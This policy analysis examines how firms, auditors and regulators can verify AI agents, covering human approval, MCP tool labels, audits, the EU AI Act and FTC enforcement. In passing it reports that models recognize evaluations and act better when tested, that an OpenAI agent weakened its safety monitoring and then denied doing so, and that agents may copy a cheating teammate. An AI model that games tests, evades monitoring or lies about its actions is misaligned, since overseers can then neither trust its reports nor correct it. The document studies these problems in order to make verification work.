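Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data on behavior rather than self-reports. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, or they may be the people who trusted the tool enough to keep using it.

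Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It suggests asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its testers' performance supports its case against approving every action. Relying on monitoring and intervention suits software development, where a developer can usually test a change and undo it. A payment may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it, and Yue's attempts to intervene failed even though she was watching.

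### Asking less often

In its August post, NIST uses the term "consent fatigue" for the habit of clicking "allow" by reflex. It compares this to an attack in which a criminal who has someone's password keeps sending login requests to that person's phone until they approve one. As a partial remedy, NIST points to "flight plans", which a person approves once for a series of actions.

NIST doesn't say which actions should still require human approval. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on the post, recommends reserving approval for "rare, high-impact steps". The National Security Agency has given similar guidance, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*. Its examples of actions that need approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records or logs. The guidance also says that designers and operators, not the agent, must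 decide where approval is necessary.

A rough calculation shows how requiring approval for fewer payments can catch more fraud. Suppose an employee could review 200 payments in a day, and three-quarters of the fraudulent ones are among the 20 largest. Suppose also that the employee, like Anthropic's testers, catches 17% of the fraud in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. Reviewing all 200 would catch about 8% of the fraud if it were spread evenly through the day, while reviewing only the 20 largest would catch about 13%. Both figures are poor, so the firm should rely on enforced limits wherever it can and use approval for what the limits can't cover.

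A rule that requires human approval for irreversible actions may apply to few actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. That estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions. The share would be much higher for an assistant whose job is to make payments.

The firm could use a flight plan for those payments. On Friday, an employee would review one list of 30 payments, with changed account numbers and unusual amounts at the top, and sign a hash of the whole list. The basic version of Wu and colleagues' specification covers only single actions, so it would need an extension to cover a list.

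### Whether the hook exists and whether people use it with care

The firm's requirement that "a person approves any payment above $500" combines two properties. The first is that the hook exists and can't be bypassed. The firm can establish this in an afternoon by attempting payments that should fail, and repeat the tests after every update.

The second is that the person pays attention. No vendor can supply evidence of this, because it depends on the firm's own employees, how many requests they get, and how rushed they are. Supervision of the same assistant could therefore vary widely between companies. A platform that admits other people's agents is in a worse position, since it may know that a customer clicked "approve" but nothing about the circumstances.

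The firm can measure employees' attention only while they work. It could occasionally show an employee a payment with the wrong account number and record whether they reject it, with the gateway set to block the payment either way. Thirty such tests a year would give only a rough estimate. If employees rejected 24 of the 30 payments, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Employees who know about the tests may also check real payments more carefully, which would distort the measurement but help the firm.

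## Properties that vendors report about themselves

An agent's software has to determine which actions need a person's approval. Many agents rely partly on labels that the developers of their tools have written. Such a label is a declared property, since only the vendor vouches for it.

### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for the connectors that link agents to other systems. The connector acts as a server that offers tools, and the agent's software acts as the client that calls them. For each tool, the server's developer can fill in four yes-or-no labels, called annotations. A March post by the maintainers of Model Context Protocol (2026) explains their use:

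| Annotation | What "yes" means | If the label is missing | What a client might do after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | Assume no | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | Assume yes | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | Assume no | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | Assume yes | Treat its output with suspicion |

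A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to treat these labels, called annotations, as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers". The client has to decide whose server it trusts before it can use the labels, so it still relies on identity. The protocol's maintainers report that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

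While the maintainers were reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it can't trust. A client could let labels from unknown servers add checks but never remove them. It loses little by asking for confirmation when such a server labels a tool destructive, and it should still ask when the server labels the tool read-only.

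Even an honest label can mislead. The invoice assistant's vendor could truthfully label its payment tool non-destructive, because a payment adds an entry to an account and deletes nothing. A client that warns only about destructive tools would then send the money without a warning. A label on one tool also can't show the risks of combining tools, such as when an agent can both search email and send messages to strangers.

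None of the four annotations covers retention. If a server stores something between calls, such as a shopping basket, the specification suggests stating the retention policy in the tool's description so that the model can read it. A vendor could also promise there to delete invoices within 24 hours, but the client's software couldn't check a sentence against the firm's policy as easily as it could check a label.

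By March, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. The maintainers recommend network controls or an isolated environment for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

### Privacy labels that browsers believed

The web had machine-readable declarations long before AI agents. In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which let a website state its privacy policy in a form that software could read. A site could also send a compact policy with each cookie, the small file that lets a site recognize a returning browser. The compact policy was a string of short codes. Some sites sent contradictory codes, such as both NOR, which meant that the site didn't store the data permanently, and IND, which meant that it kept the data indefinitely.

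Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and automatically checked them for nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Internet Explorer would have accepted 98% of the faulty policies under its default settings, because it looked only for combinations of codes classed as unsatisfactory and ignored codes it didn't recognize.

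The default settings treated cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, as follows:

| What the third party sent | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked the cookie |
| An honest policy admitting that it collected personal data without offering a choice | Blocked the cookie |
| A false policy denying this | Accepted the cookie |
| A meaningless word | Accepted the cookie |

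Under P3P, a company that wanted to track people did better with a false policy than with an honest one. The false policy didn't even have to be plausible. Amazon's compact policy was "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's was "HONK". P3P treated a missing code as a statement that the site did not engage in the practice, so a policy with no real codes counted as denying every practice the codes covered.

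Many sites copied their policies from elsewhere. The researchers found 2,756 sites using an invalid policy that Microsoft's support website had recommended as a workaround for a problem with Internet Explorer. They found 4,360 sites using another policy, which a blog post had recommended for getting cookies past any privacy setting. This second policy contained no formal errors, so it passed the automated check. The researchers looked at 30 of the sites that used it and found written privacy policies at only 15, none of which matched the codes.

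At least 34% of the policies were therefore inaccurate, but that figure overstates the share of companies that got them wrong, because some companies hosted many sites. Counted by domain name, the error rate was 24%. Some of the errors were typing mistakes. A privacy seal from the company TRUSTe made no apparent difference. Of 391 sites with both a seal and a compact policy, 134 (also 34%) had errors.

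MCP gives developers a similar incentive to mislabel tools. Clients should assume that an unlabeled tool could do damage, so a developer can spare users a confirmation on every call by labeling it read-only. MCP's rule about trusted servers addresses this only if clients enforce it more strictly than they do now.

### What AI vendors disclose

Most information about AI products is in documents written for people to read, and much of what a careful buyer would want is missing. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with developers. They looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, which made 240 entries in total, and found nothing for 135 of them.

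Only four of the agents had their own system card, which is a developer's report on an agent's risks and test results. Most vendors that published safety information described the underlying model but not the agent's tools, memory or approval steps. Vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had capability benchmark results, often without safety results.

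The invoice assistant would probably count as an enterprise agent, the category with the least safety information. Two-thirds of the entries for enterprise agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Vendors of enterprise agents tended to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that a named company had tested its Breeze agents for security weaknesses, but not how the company tested them or what it found. A customer who sees only that statement is relying on HubSpot's account of the test, even though an outside company ran it.

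An empty entry means that the researchers found no public record of testing, though the vendor may have done some. The researchers sent developers their findings and gave them four weeks to make corrections, but developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

The companies that develop the underlying models have also become less forthcoming. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before, though stricter indicators may explain part of the drop. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero in a category that covers basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. Only 30% of the companies Stanford contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

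Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than the rest. That may be because business customers ask for this information. If so, a buyer could get more of it by making disclosure a condition of purchase.

Neither index tests the products, so a high score shows that a company discloses a lot and not that its disclosures are true.

A firm could also ask the assistant itself whether it keeps invoices. The answer would be very weak evidence, because the model has no access to the vendor's backups or error logs and the vendor can tell it what to answer. An agent can even misreport its own actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

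### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits cover

Vendors who want stronger evidence than their own claims usually pay for an audit. In the agent index, 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard. Two common standards are SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

A SOC 2 examination covers controls such as who can open customer files and how the company removes access when an employee leaves. Security is always in scope, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

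ISO 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI work. For example, it requires the organization to assign responsibilities, assess risks and the impact on people, and review its own performance. A certificate shows that a certification body found such a management system in place, but it doesn't show that any particular AI product is accurate, is secure or doesn't store invoices.

The two compare as follows:

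| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Controls over a system that the vendor describes | The vendor's process for managing AI |
| Who chooses the scope | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who hires and pays the auditor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Time covered | A past period | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| What a customer can usually see | A detailed report, often under a confidentiality agreement | A certificate and a statement of scope |

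Suppose the invoice vendor has a clean SOC 2 report. If the report left confidentiality and privacy out of scope, the auditor may never have looked at deletion. If the report included them, the auditor judged the controls against the vendor's own commitments, so a vendor that promises deletion within 90 days can keep every invoice for 89 days and still get a clean report. The report may also exclude the controls of subcontractors, such as the AI laboratory that runs the model and the cloud provider that stores the backups.

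A firm can find all of this in the full report, which also lists the auditor's tests and any failures. But Corporate Compliance Insights describes buyers who demand a SOC 2 report, feel reassured when they get it, and move on.

### The auditor's incentives

An auditor known for failing clients will lose business to one who isn't. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose measurements other inspectors sometimes repeated. These auditors reported much more truthfully,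 and the factories then polluted less.

AI vendors pick and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, although factory emissions are easier to remeasure than a company's controls, and the vendors' auditors may be more honest.

In the United States, peer review is the main check on the accounting firms. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), a firm enrolled in the program must have its accounting and auditing practice reviewed once every three years. Lema AI, a software vendor, points out that a new firm can therefore sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for reviewers, issued because firms are performing more SOC 2 examinations.

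### The allegations against Delve

Some SOC 2 reports may have involved hardly any auditing. The startup Delve sells software that automates much of the preparation for compliance audits. On March 19, 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of self-described former customers, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company faked evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms approved the reports without real scrutiny. The group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and found 493 nearly identical.

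Delve denies the allegations. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve as saying "We have never signed an audit report" and explaining that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certifications.

Much less than this has been established. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it. The AICPA said it would take action against its members if the auditors turned out to have broken professional standards, worked without a license or failed to enroll in peer review. Neither step is a finding of fraud.

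The similarity of the reports is weak evidence by itself. Infinity Compliance describes the leaked documents as drafts, and small companies that use the same software to meet the same standard would have similar reports. The more serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. If that is true, customers received a declaration that looked like an audit. Delve's defense that it isn't the auditor would shift some of the blame to the audit firms, but it wouldn't make the reports more reliable.

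*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the liability, so even a buyer that did nothing wrong has a reason to check a vendor's report. The firm that wants the invoice assistant could look up the auditor's license and latest peer review, and ask the auditor whether it issued the report. It could also check that the report describes tests specific to this vendor, such as a search for old invoices in a named backup system.

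### What a behavioral test establishes

A firm or an auditor can also test the assistant itself. Suppose an auditor gives it *n* invoices that contain malicious instructions, and it ignores the instructions every time. As with the fake invoices in a deletion audit, a perfect result can hide occasional failures. The highest failure rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

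To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the test resembles the work and that the system behaves the same way in both. But a model's answers can vary from one try to the next. If an assistant has a 98% chance of reading a certain invoice correctly on each independent try, it has only about an 82% chance of reading it correctly ten times in a row (0.98¹⁰). It might therefore read an invoice correctly in a test and misread the same invoice next month. It might also misread one with a slightly different layout. To measure its reliability, an auditor has to repeat the questions and vary them.

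Some models can also tell when they are in a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models have improved a great deal since then. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that this awareness changes behavior, with models taking fewer covert actions when their reasoning identified the situation as a test.

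Suppose a model recognizes a fraction *r* of the tests. Let *a* be the rate at which it misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and *b* the rate when it doesn't. The auditor will measure

*m* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

If the model recognizes 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, the auditor will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. Running more tests will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. Making the tests harder to recognize would be better. For example, the firm could run the assistant on its real invoices for a month, with the payment gateway recording the payments instead of sending them.

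A realistic test of one agent may still miss what it does around other agents. Agents that work together read each other's output, so an agent that rarely cheats alone might copy a teammate that cheats. For example, after seeing another agent mark invoices as checked without opening them, it might start doing the same.

An auditor who tested such an agent alone could truthfully certify that it rarely cheats. In Shajari's terms, the certificate would be valid but not applicable once the agent joined a team. If the firm plans to have several assistants check one another's invoices, the auditor should test them together and include one that cheats.

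### Holding vendors to what they declare

Declarations are still useful, partly because a vendor can face legal action for false ones. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, its social media subsidiary X Corp., and the companies, formerly known as xAI, that developed the chatbot Grok. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, reports that the states accuse the companies of telling users that their products were safe while Grok produced sexualized images of children and of adults who had not consented. Oregon also challenges the product's design, but Virginia's only claim concerns alleged misrepresentation and concealment. The courts have not decided either case.

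The threat of a lawsuit deters false claims only if someone is likely to sue. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. Eight years later, according to Leon and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy, though it appeared to have the authority to do so. An unknown vendor with few assets may also have little to lose from being sued.

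A precise declaration also gives an auditor something to check. An auditor can test "we delete every invoice within 24 hours, including from backups" by restoring a backup and searching it, but can't test "we take privacy seriously". If declarations are machine-readable, researchers can check thousands of vendors at once, as they did in the P3P study. They could also compare one declaration with another. For example, the video site Hulu used a code meaning that it linked no personally identifiable data to its cookies, but according to its written privacy policy, it did.

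Internet Explorer could have run the automated checks itself and treated faulty policies as unsatisfactory. Leon and colleagues expected that this would have reduced the error rate by giving companies a reason to correct their policies, but they thought errors that are harder to detect might have become more common.

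## What regulators and firms can check

Collecting vendors' declarations is easy, but checking them requires access to the systems they describe. A small business, a cloud platform and a government agency can get very different amounts of access. The table shows the best evidence each can realistically obtain about an assistant that runs on its vendor's servers. The costs are rough estimates.

| Property | Who checks | Best evidence | Cost | What remains unchecked |
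|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Small firm | Limits at its bank and mail provider, which it tests by attempting forbidden actions | An afternoon | Harm within the limits |
| Scoping | Large firm or cloud platform | Its own gateway, with a narrow token for each task | A team of engineers | Harm within the limits, and forgotten routes around the gateway |
| Scoping | Regulator | Documents, logs and tests during an inspection | Weeks per company | Later changes, and companies it doesn't inspect |
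| Retention | Small firm | The vendor's full audit report, plus a contract | A few hours of reading | Copies outside the audit's scope |
| Retention | Large firm or cloud platform | Attestation, plus an audit that it commissions | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Copies that leave by a route nobody measured |
| Retention | Regulator | Internal documents, sworn testimony and searches of the vendor's systems | Months, or years if the vendor goes to court | Copies nobody recorded, and vendors it doesn't investigate |
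| Confirmation | Small firm | Payments that fail without approval | An afternoon | Whether the approver reads the requests |
| Confirmation | Large firm or cloud platform | The same tests, plus fake requests that measure attention | Continuing staff time | Attention to rare kinds of request |
| Confirmation | Regulator | Records of who approved what, and how quickly | Weeks per company | Why they approved it |

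A small firm can check scoping and confirmation about as well as a regulator can, because it controls its own bank account and mailbox. Many banks already let a business customer set payment limits and require a second person's approval.

A customer's size matters more for checking retention. A large customer can negotiate the right to inspect a vendor, or refuse to buy without attestation, while a small one usually gets the standard contract. A regulator can demand documents that no customer would see, but it can't inspect many companies. If it has 20 inspectors who each complete ten inspections a year, it will reach each of 4,000 companies about once in 20 years.

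### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk no matter who makes it, but a company could use the same model to sort invoices without taking on any high-risk duties. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must ensure that the system has certain properties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of these duties as amended in July 2026.

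The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and let both the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system) monitor how it works. For most systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. But for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act specifies that logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. An inspector can check for those four items, but has to use judgment to decide whether a hiring tool, which has no such list, logs enough.

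Another duty concerns human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote face recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

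An inspector can test a stop button in a minute, but would find it much harder to establish whether an overseer stays alert to automation bias. The Act sets no approval rate or detection rate that would count as failing.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it chose beforehand, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A buyer could therefore compare two hiring tools by their stated accuracy, but tools with quite different accuracy might both comply with the Act.

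### Who assesses a high-risk system, and from when

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess their own systems. The provider checks its design and documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Compliance is then a declared property, though a false declaration can bring legal penalties.

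Some systems need an outside examiner, which the Act calls a notified body. A provider of biometric systems can avoid one only by fully applying recognized European standards or common specifications. AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment, which often involves a notified body. The identification number of any notified body that took part appears next to the CE mark, so a buyer can tell an audited system from a self-assessed one.

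These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. A stand-alone system that goes on the market before its start date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Two identical hiring tools could be subject to different legal requirements because one went on sale a month earlier. Until the duties apply, a customer who wants the logging or oversight described in the Act has to ask for it in the contract.

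The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, notes that technical standards and national arrangements for governance and assessment were late, and describes the resulting burden as "heavier than expected". A government can ban a named company in a one-page document. If it requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" instead, somebody has to define what that means for a tool that screens job applicants, and somebody qualified has to check that the tool meets the definition.

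The vendor's identity still affects who supervises a system. As Orrick explains, the EU's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring agent that an AI laboratory built on its own model, but a national authority would normally supervise the same agent if a small vendor built it on the laboratory's model. The amendments also clarify the AI Office's power to inspect companies remotely and on site, and let it recover its costs when it establishes a violation.

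### State laws that select developers by size

Three US states instead base their rules on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires a framework, but gives companies 72 hours to report incidents.

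Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this. Customers should then have better evidence of a developer's safety practices than the developer's own account, though the value of the audits will depend on what the auditors examine and how independent they are.

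Legislators worry that a model could help cause a catastrophe, and they use revenue as a proxy for that risk. A regulator can check revenue in a company's accounts, but a smaller company with an equally dangerous model escapes the main duties.

California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer's declaration therefore has some legal weight even before anyone tests the model.

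The firm can learn little about its invoice assistant from these laws. The assistant's vendor is almost certainly too small to be covered. The laboratory that supplies the model may be large enough. If so, the firm could read in the laboratory's framework how it tests whether the model can help someone build a weapon, but would not learn whether invoices stay in a backup.

### Federal purchasing

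When the US government buys AI, it uses rules based on identity and rules based on properties. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, tells agencies to favor AI made in the United States, which is an identity rule. It also tells them to write contracts that, regardless of the vendor, prohibit training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without its consent. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to provide human oversight. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the House chairs' proposal on Chinese models are both based on name or origin.

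Cloud services that agencies buy normally also go through FedRAMP, the federal program for assessing their security. Traditionally, a vendor wrote hundreds of pages describing how it met a long catalog of security controls, and usually needed an agency to sponsor its application. A newcomer with no government customers could therefore struggle to get the approval it needed to win one.

FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, works differently:

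1. The program states the security outcomes it wants, called key security indicators. One is that staff log in by a method that resists phishing.
2. The vendor sets up software that checks its own systems against the indicators and produces results in a machine-readable form.
3. An independent assessor examines whether those checks are sound.
4. The vendor keeps running the checks. The 2025 rules required automated ones at least every seven days at the lowest security level, and every three days at the next.

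The pilot also dropped the need for a sponsor.

An annual audit report can be eleven months old when a customer reads it, and frequent checks help by providing newer evidence. If the vendor turned off phishing-resistant logins, the results should show it within a week. But the vendor's own software produces those results, so the agency relies on the assessor to notice if the software reports success even when a protection is off. Machine-readable evidence is easier to compare and faster to update than a written report, but it isn't necessarily harder to fake.

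FedRAMP publishes a list of the services that pass, and agencies choose from it, so an evaluation of properties ends in a list of names. A small agency can't review every cloud service itself, so this division of labor seems reasonable as long as FedRAMP removes services that stop meeting the requirements. But the indicators mostly concern the security of the cloud service, and an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice could run on a service that meets all of them.

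### Penalties for false claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including false claims about products, without a special AI law. It has to show that the company's claim was misleading in a way that mattered to customers, but it doesn't have to define what a good product would be.

The FTC has already enforced a retention promise. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had told users of its photo app that it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC's complaint, the company kept the pictures indefinitely until at least October 2019. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those pictures, along with the face recognition models it had trained on users' photos. Everalbum paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim of this kind.

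In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado for advertising that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC cited testing in which the tool was 53% accurate on general content. A customer could have run a similar test by giving the tool a few hundred texts of known origin, but Everalbum's customers could not have searched its servers to check whether it had deleted their photos.

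In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation can produce evidence about a vendor's declarations that even a large bank couldn't get as a customer, though it isn't a finding that anyone lied.

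The FTC helps the invoice firm mainly by deterring the vendor. If the vendor kept invoices for years anyway, the FTC might never find out. If the FTC did find out, it would probably act too late to keep the suppliers' bank details from leaking.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST can't punish anyone, but many companies and agencies follow its guidance. Its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, plans a project on identity and authorization for AI agents. Booth and colleagues published a concept paper for the project in February 2026 and took comments until April 2. The project would produce a practice guide with example systems, which NIST would build in its laboratories from commercially available products.

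The paper suggests three settings: agents that help office staff, agents that analyze security data, and agents that write and release software. It proposes to explore five matters:

- telling agents apart from people
- controlling what agents may do
- linking agents to the users they act for
- logging their actions
- tracking where their prompts and data came from.

The paper describes controlling what agents may do by enforcing access decisions "based on the identity of the AI agent". But one of the standards under consideration is a form of attribute-based access control, which can also use other properties. The five matters don't include how long a vendor keeps data.

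Some organizations want an AI agent's identity to include more information about its properties. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent should need a certificate of safe behavior before acting in sensitive settings, and proposes this as a fourth demonstration, linked to insurance. Certification would require a test that predicts behavior well enough to base access on, and it is doubtful that any test can do so while models can often detect tests. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to verifiable claims about an agent's code and model. Attestation can already support such claims, within its limits. The OpenID Foundation (2026) warned NIST that people expect detailed answers from an identity infrastructure that is "still maturing".

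The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, and now reviews feedback as it arrives. NIST also drew on the comments in its August post, where it found that companies and identity vendors agree on giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. It also concluded that existing standards allow tightly scoped tokens that work only with their intended recipient. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed on October 27. According to Galluzzo, the demonstration was still only planned in November.

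The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. That makes sense for a laboratory demonstration, because an enterprise can control both its agents and the systems they use. External agents are harder, according to the August post, because a company has little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from a human if the consumer has shared a password with it. But websites that meet unknown shopping agents, and firms considering assistants from unknown vendors, are the relying parties that most need help. For now, NIST can tell such a firm how to limit an agent's access, but it has much less to offer on whether to believe the vendor.

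Government agencies have a similar problem with their own AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said the agencies did not yet have a unified system to establish an agent's identity.

### How much an audit improves the odds

A firm that worries about data retention will therefore rely mostly on audits. To estimate how much audits help, suppose that 100 vendors promise to delete invoices within 24 hours and 20 break the promise. A firm that accepts these promises without an audit admits all 100 vendors, so 20% of the vendors it admits break their promise.

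Now suppose the firm requires an audit that catches 75% of violators and wrongly fails 10% of the vendors that keep their promise. The audit passes 5 of the 20 violators and 72 of the 80 honest vendors. The firm admits 77 vendors, and 5 of them, or 6.5%, are violators.

In general, let *b* be the share of vendors that break the promise, *s* the share of violators that the audit catches, and *f* the share of honest vendors that it wrongly fails. The share of violators among the admitted vendors is

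*b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

The results change as follows under other assumptions:

| Admission rule | Violators admitted | Honest vendors admitted | Violators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations only | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Audit as described | 5 | 72 | 6.5% |
| Audit catches 90% of violators | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |
| Audit catches 25% of violators | 15 | 72 | 17.2% |
| Audit as described, but 40 vendors are violators | 10 | 54 | 15.6% |
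| Vendors that fail may try a second auditor | about 9 | about 79 | 9.9% |
| List of ten vendors, typical of the 100 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| List of ten vendors, one of them a violator | 1 | 9 | 10% |

An audit that catches only a quarter of violators is barely better than a declaration. An auditor who failed vendors at random would leave the share at 20%, no matter how many failed. The firm can't observe the catch rate, but it is probably lower when the vendor picks and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

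Audits are also less useful if violations are rare. If only 4 of the 100 vendors were violators, the audit would exclude 3 of them and about 10 honest vendors.

The row with a second auditor assumes that the two auditors' mistakes are independent and that vendors show only the passing report. Retrying helps honest vendors that failed by bad luck, but it also lets in almost twice as many violators. A firm can guard against this by asking vendors to disclose every audit they started.

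If one of the ten vendors on a list is a violator, the violators' share is 10%, which is worse than the 6.5% among vendors that pass the audit. The list also excludes 71 honest vendors, compared with 8 for the audit. That may not matter to a firm that needs only one assistant, unless one of the 71 is cheaper or better. The firm could also audit the vendors on its list, which would reduce the violators' share to about 3%.

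### Who pays for certification

A certificate can open a market to newcomers because many customers can rely on the same one. Suppose an audit costs $30,000 a year and each customer would otherwise spend $2,000 a year reviewing the vendor. The audit saves money overall if more than 15 customers accept it instead of doing their own reviews. It also gives unknown vendors a way to qualify.

Audit costs weigh more heavily on small vendors. A $30,000 audit would take 30% of the revenue of a vendor with ten customers who each pay $10,000 a year, but only 0.3% for a vendor with a thousand such customers. If customers demand a certificate but still choose a familiar name, a new vendor gains nothing by paying for the audit.

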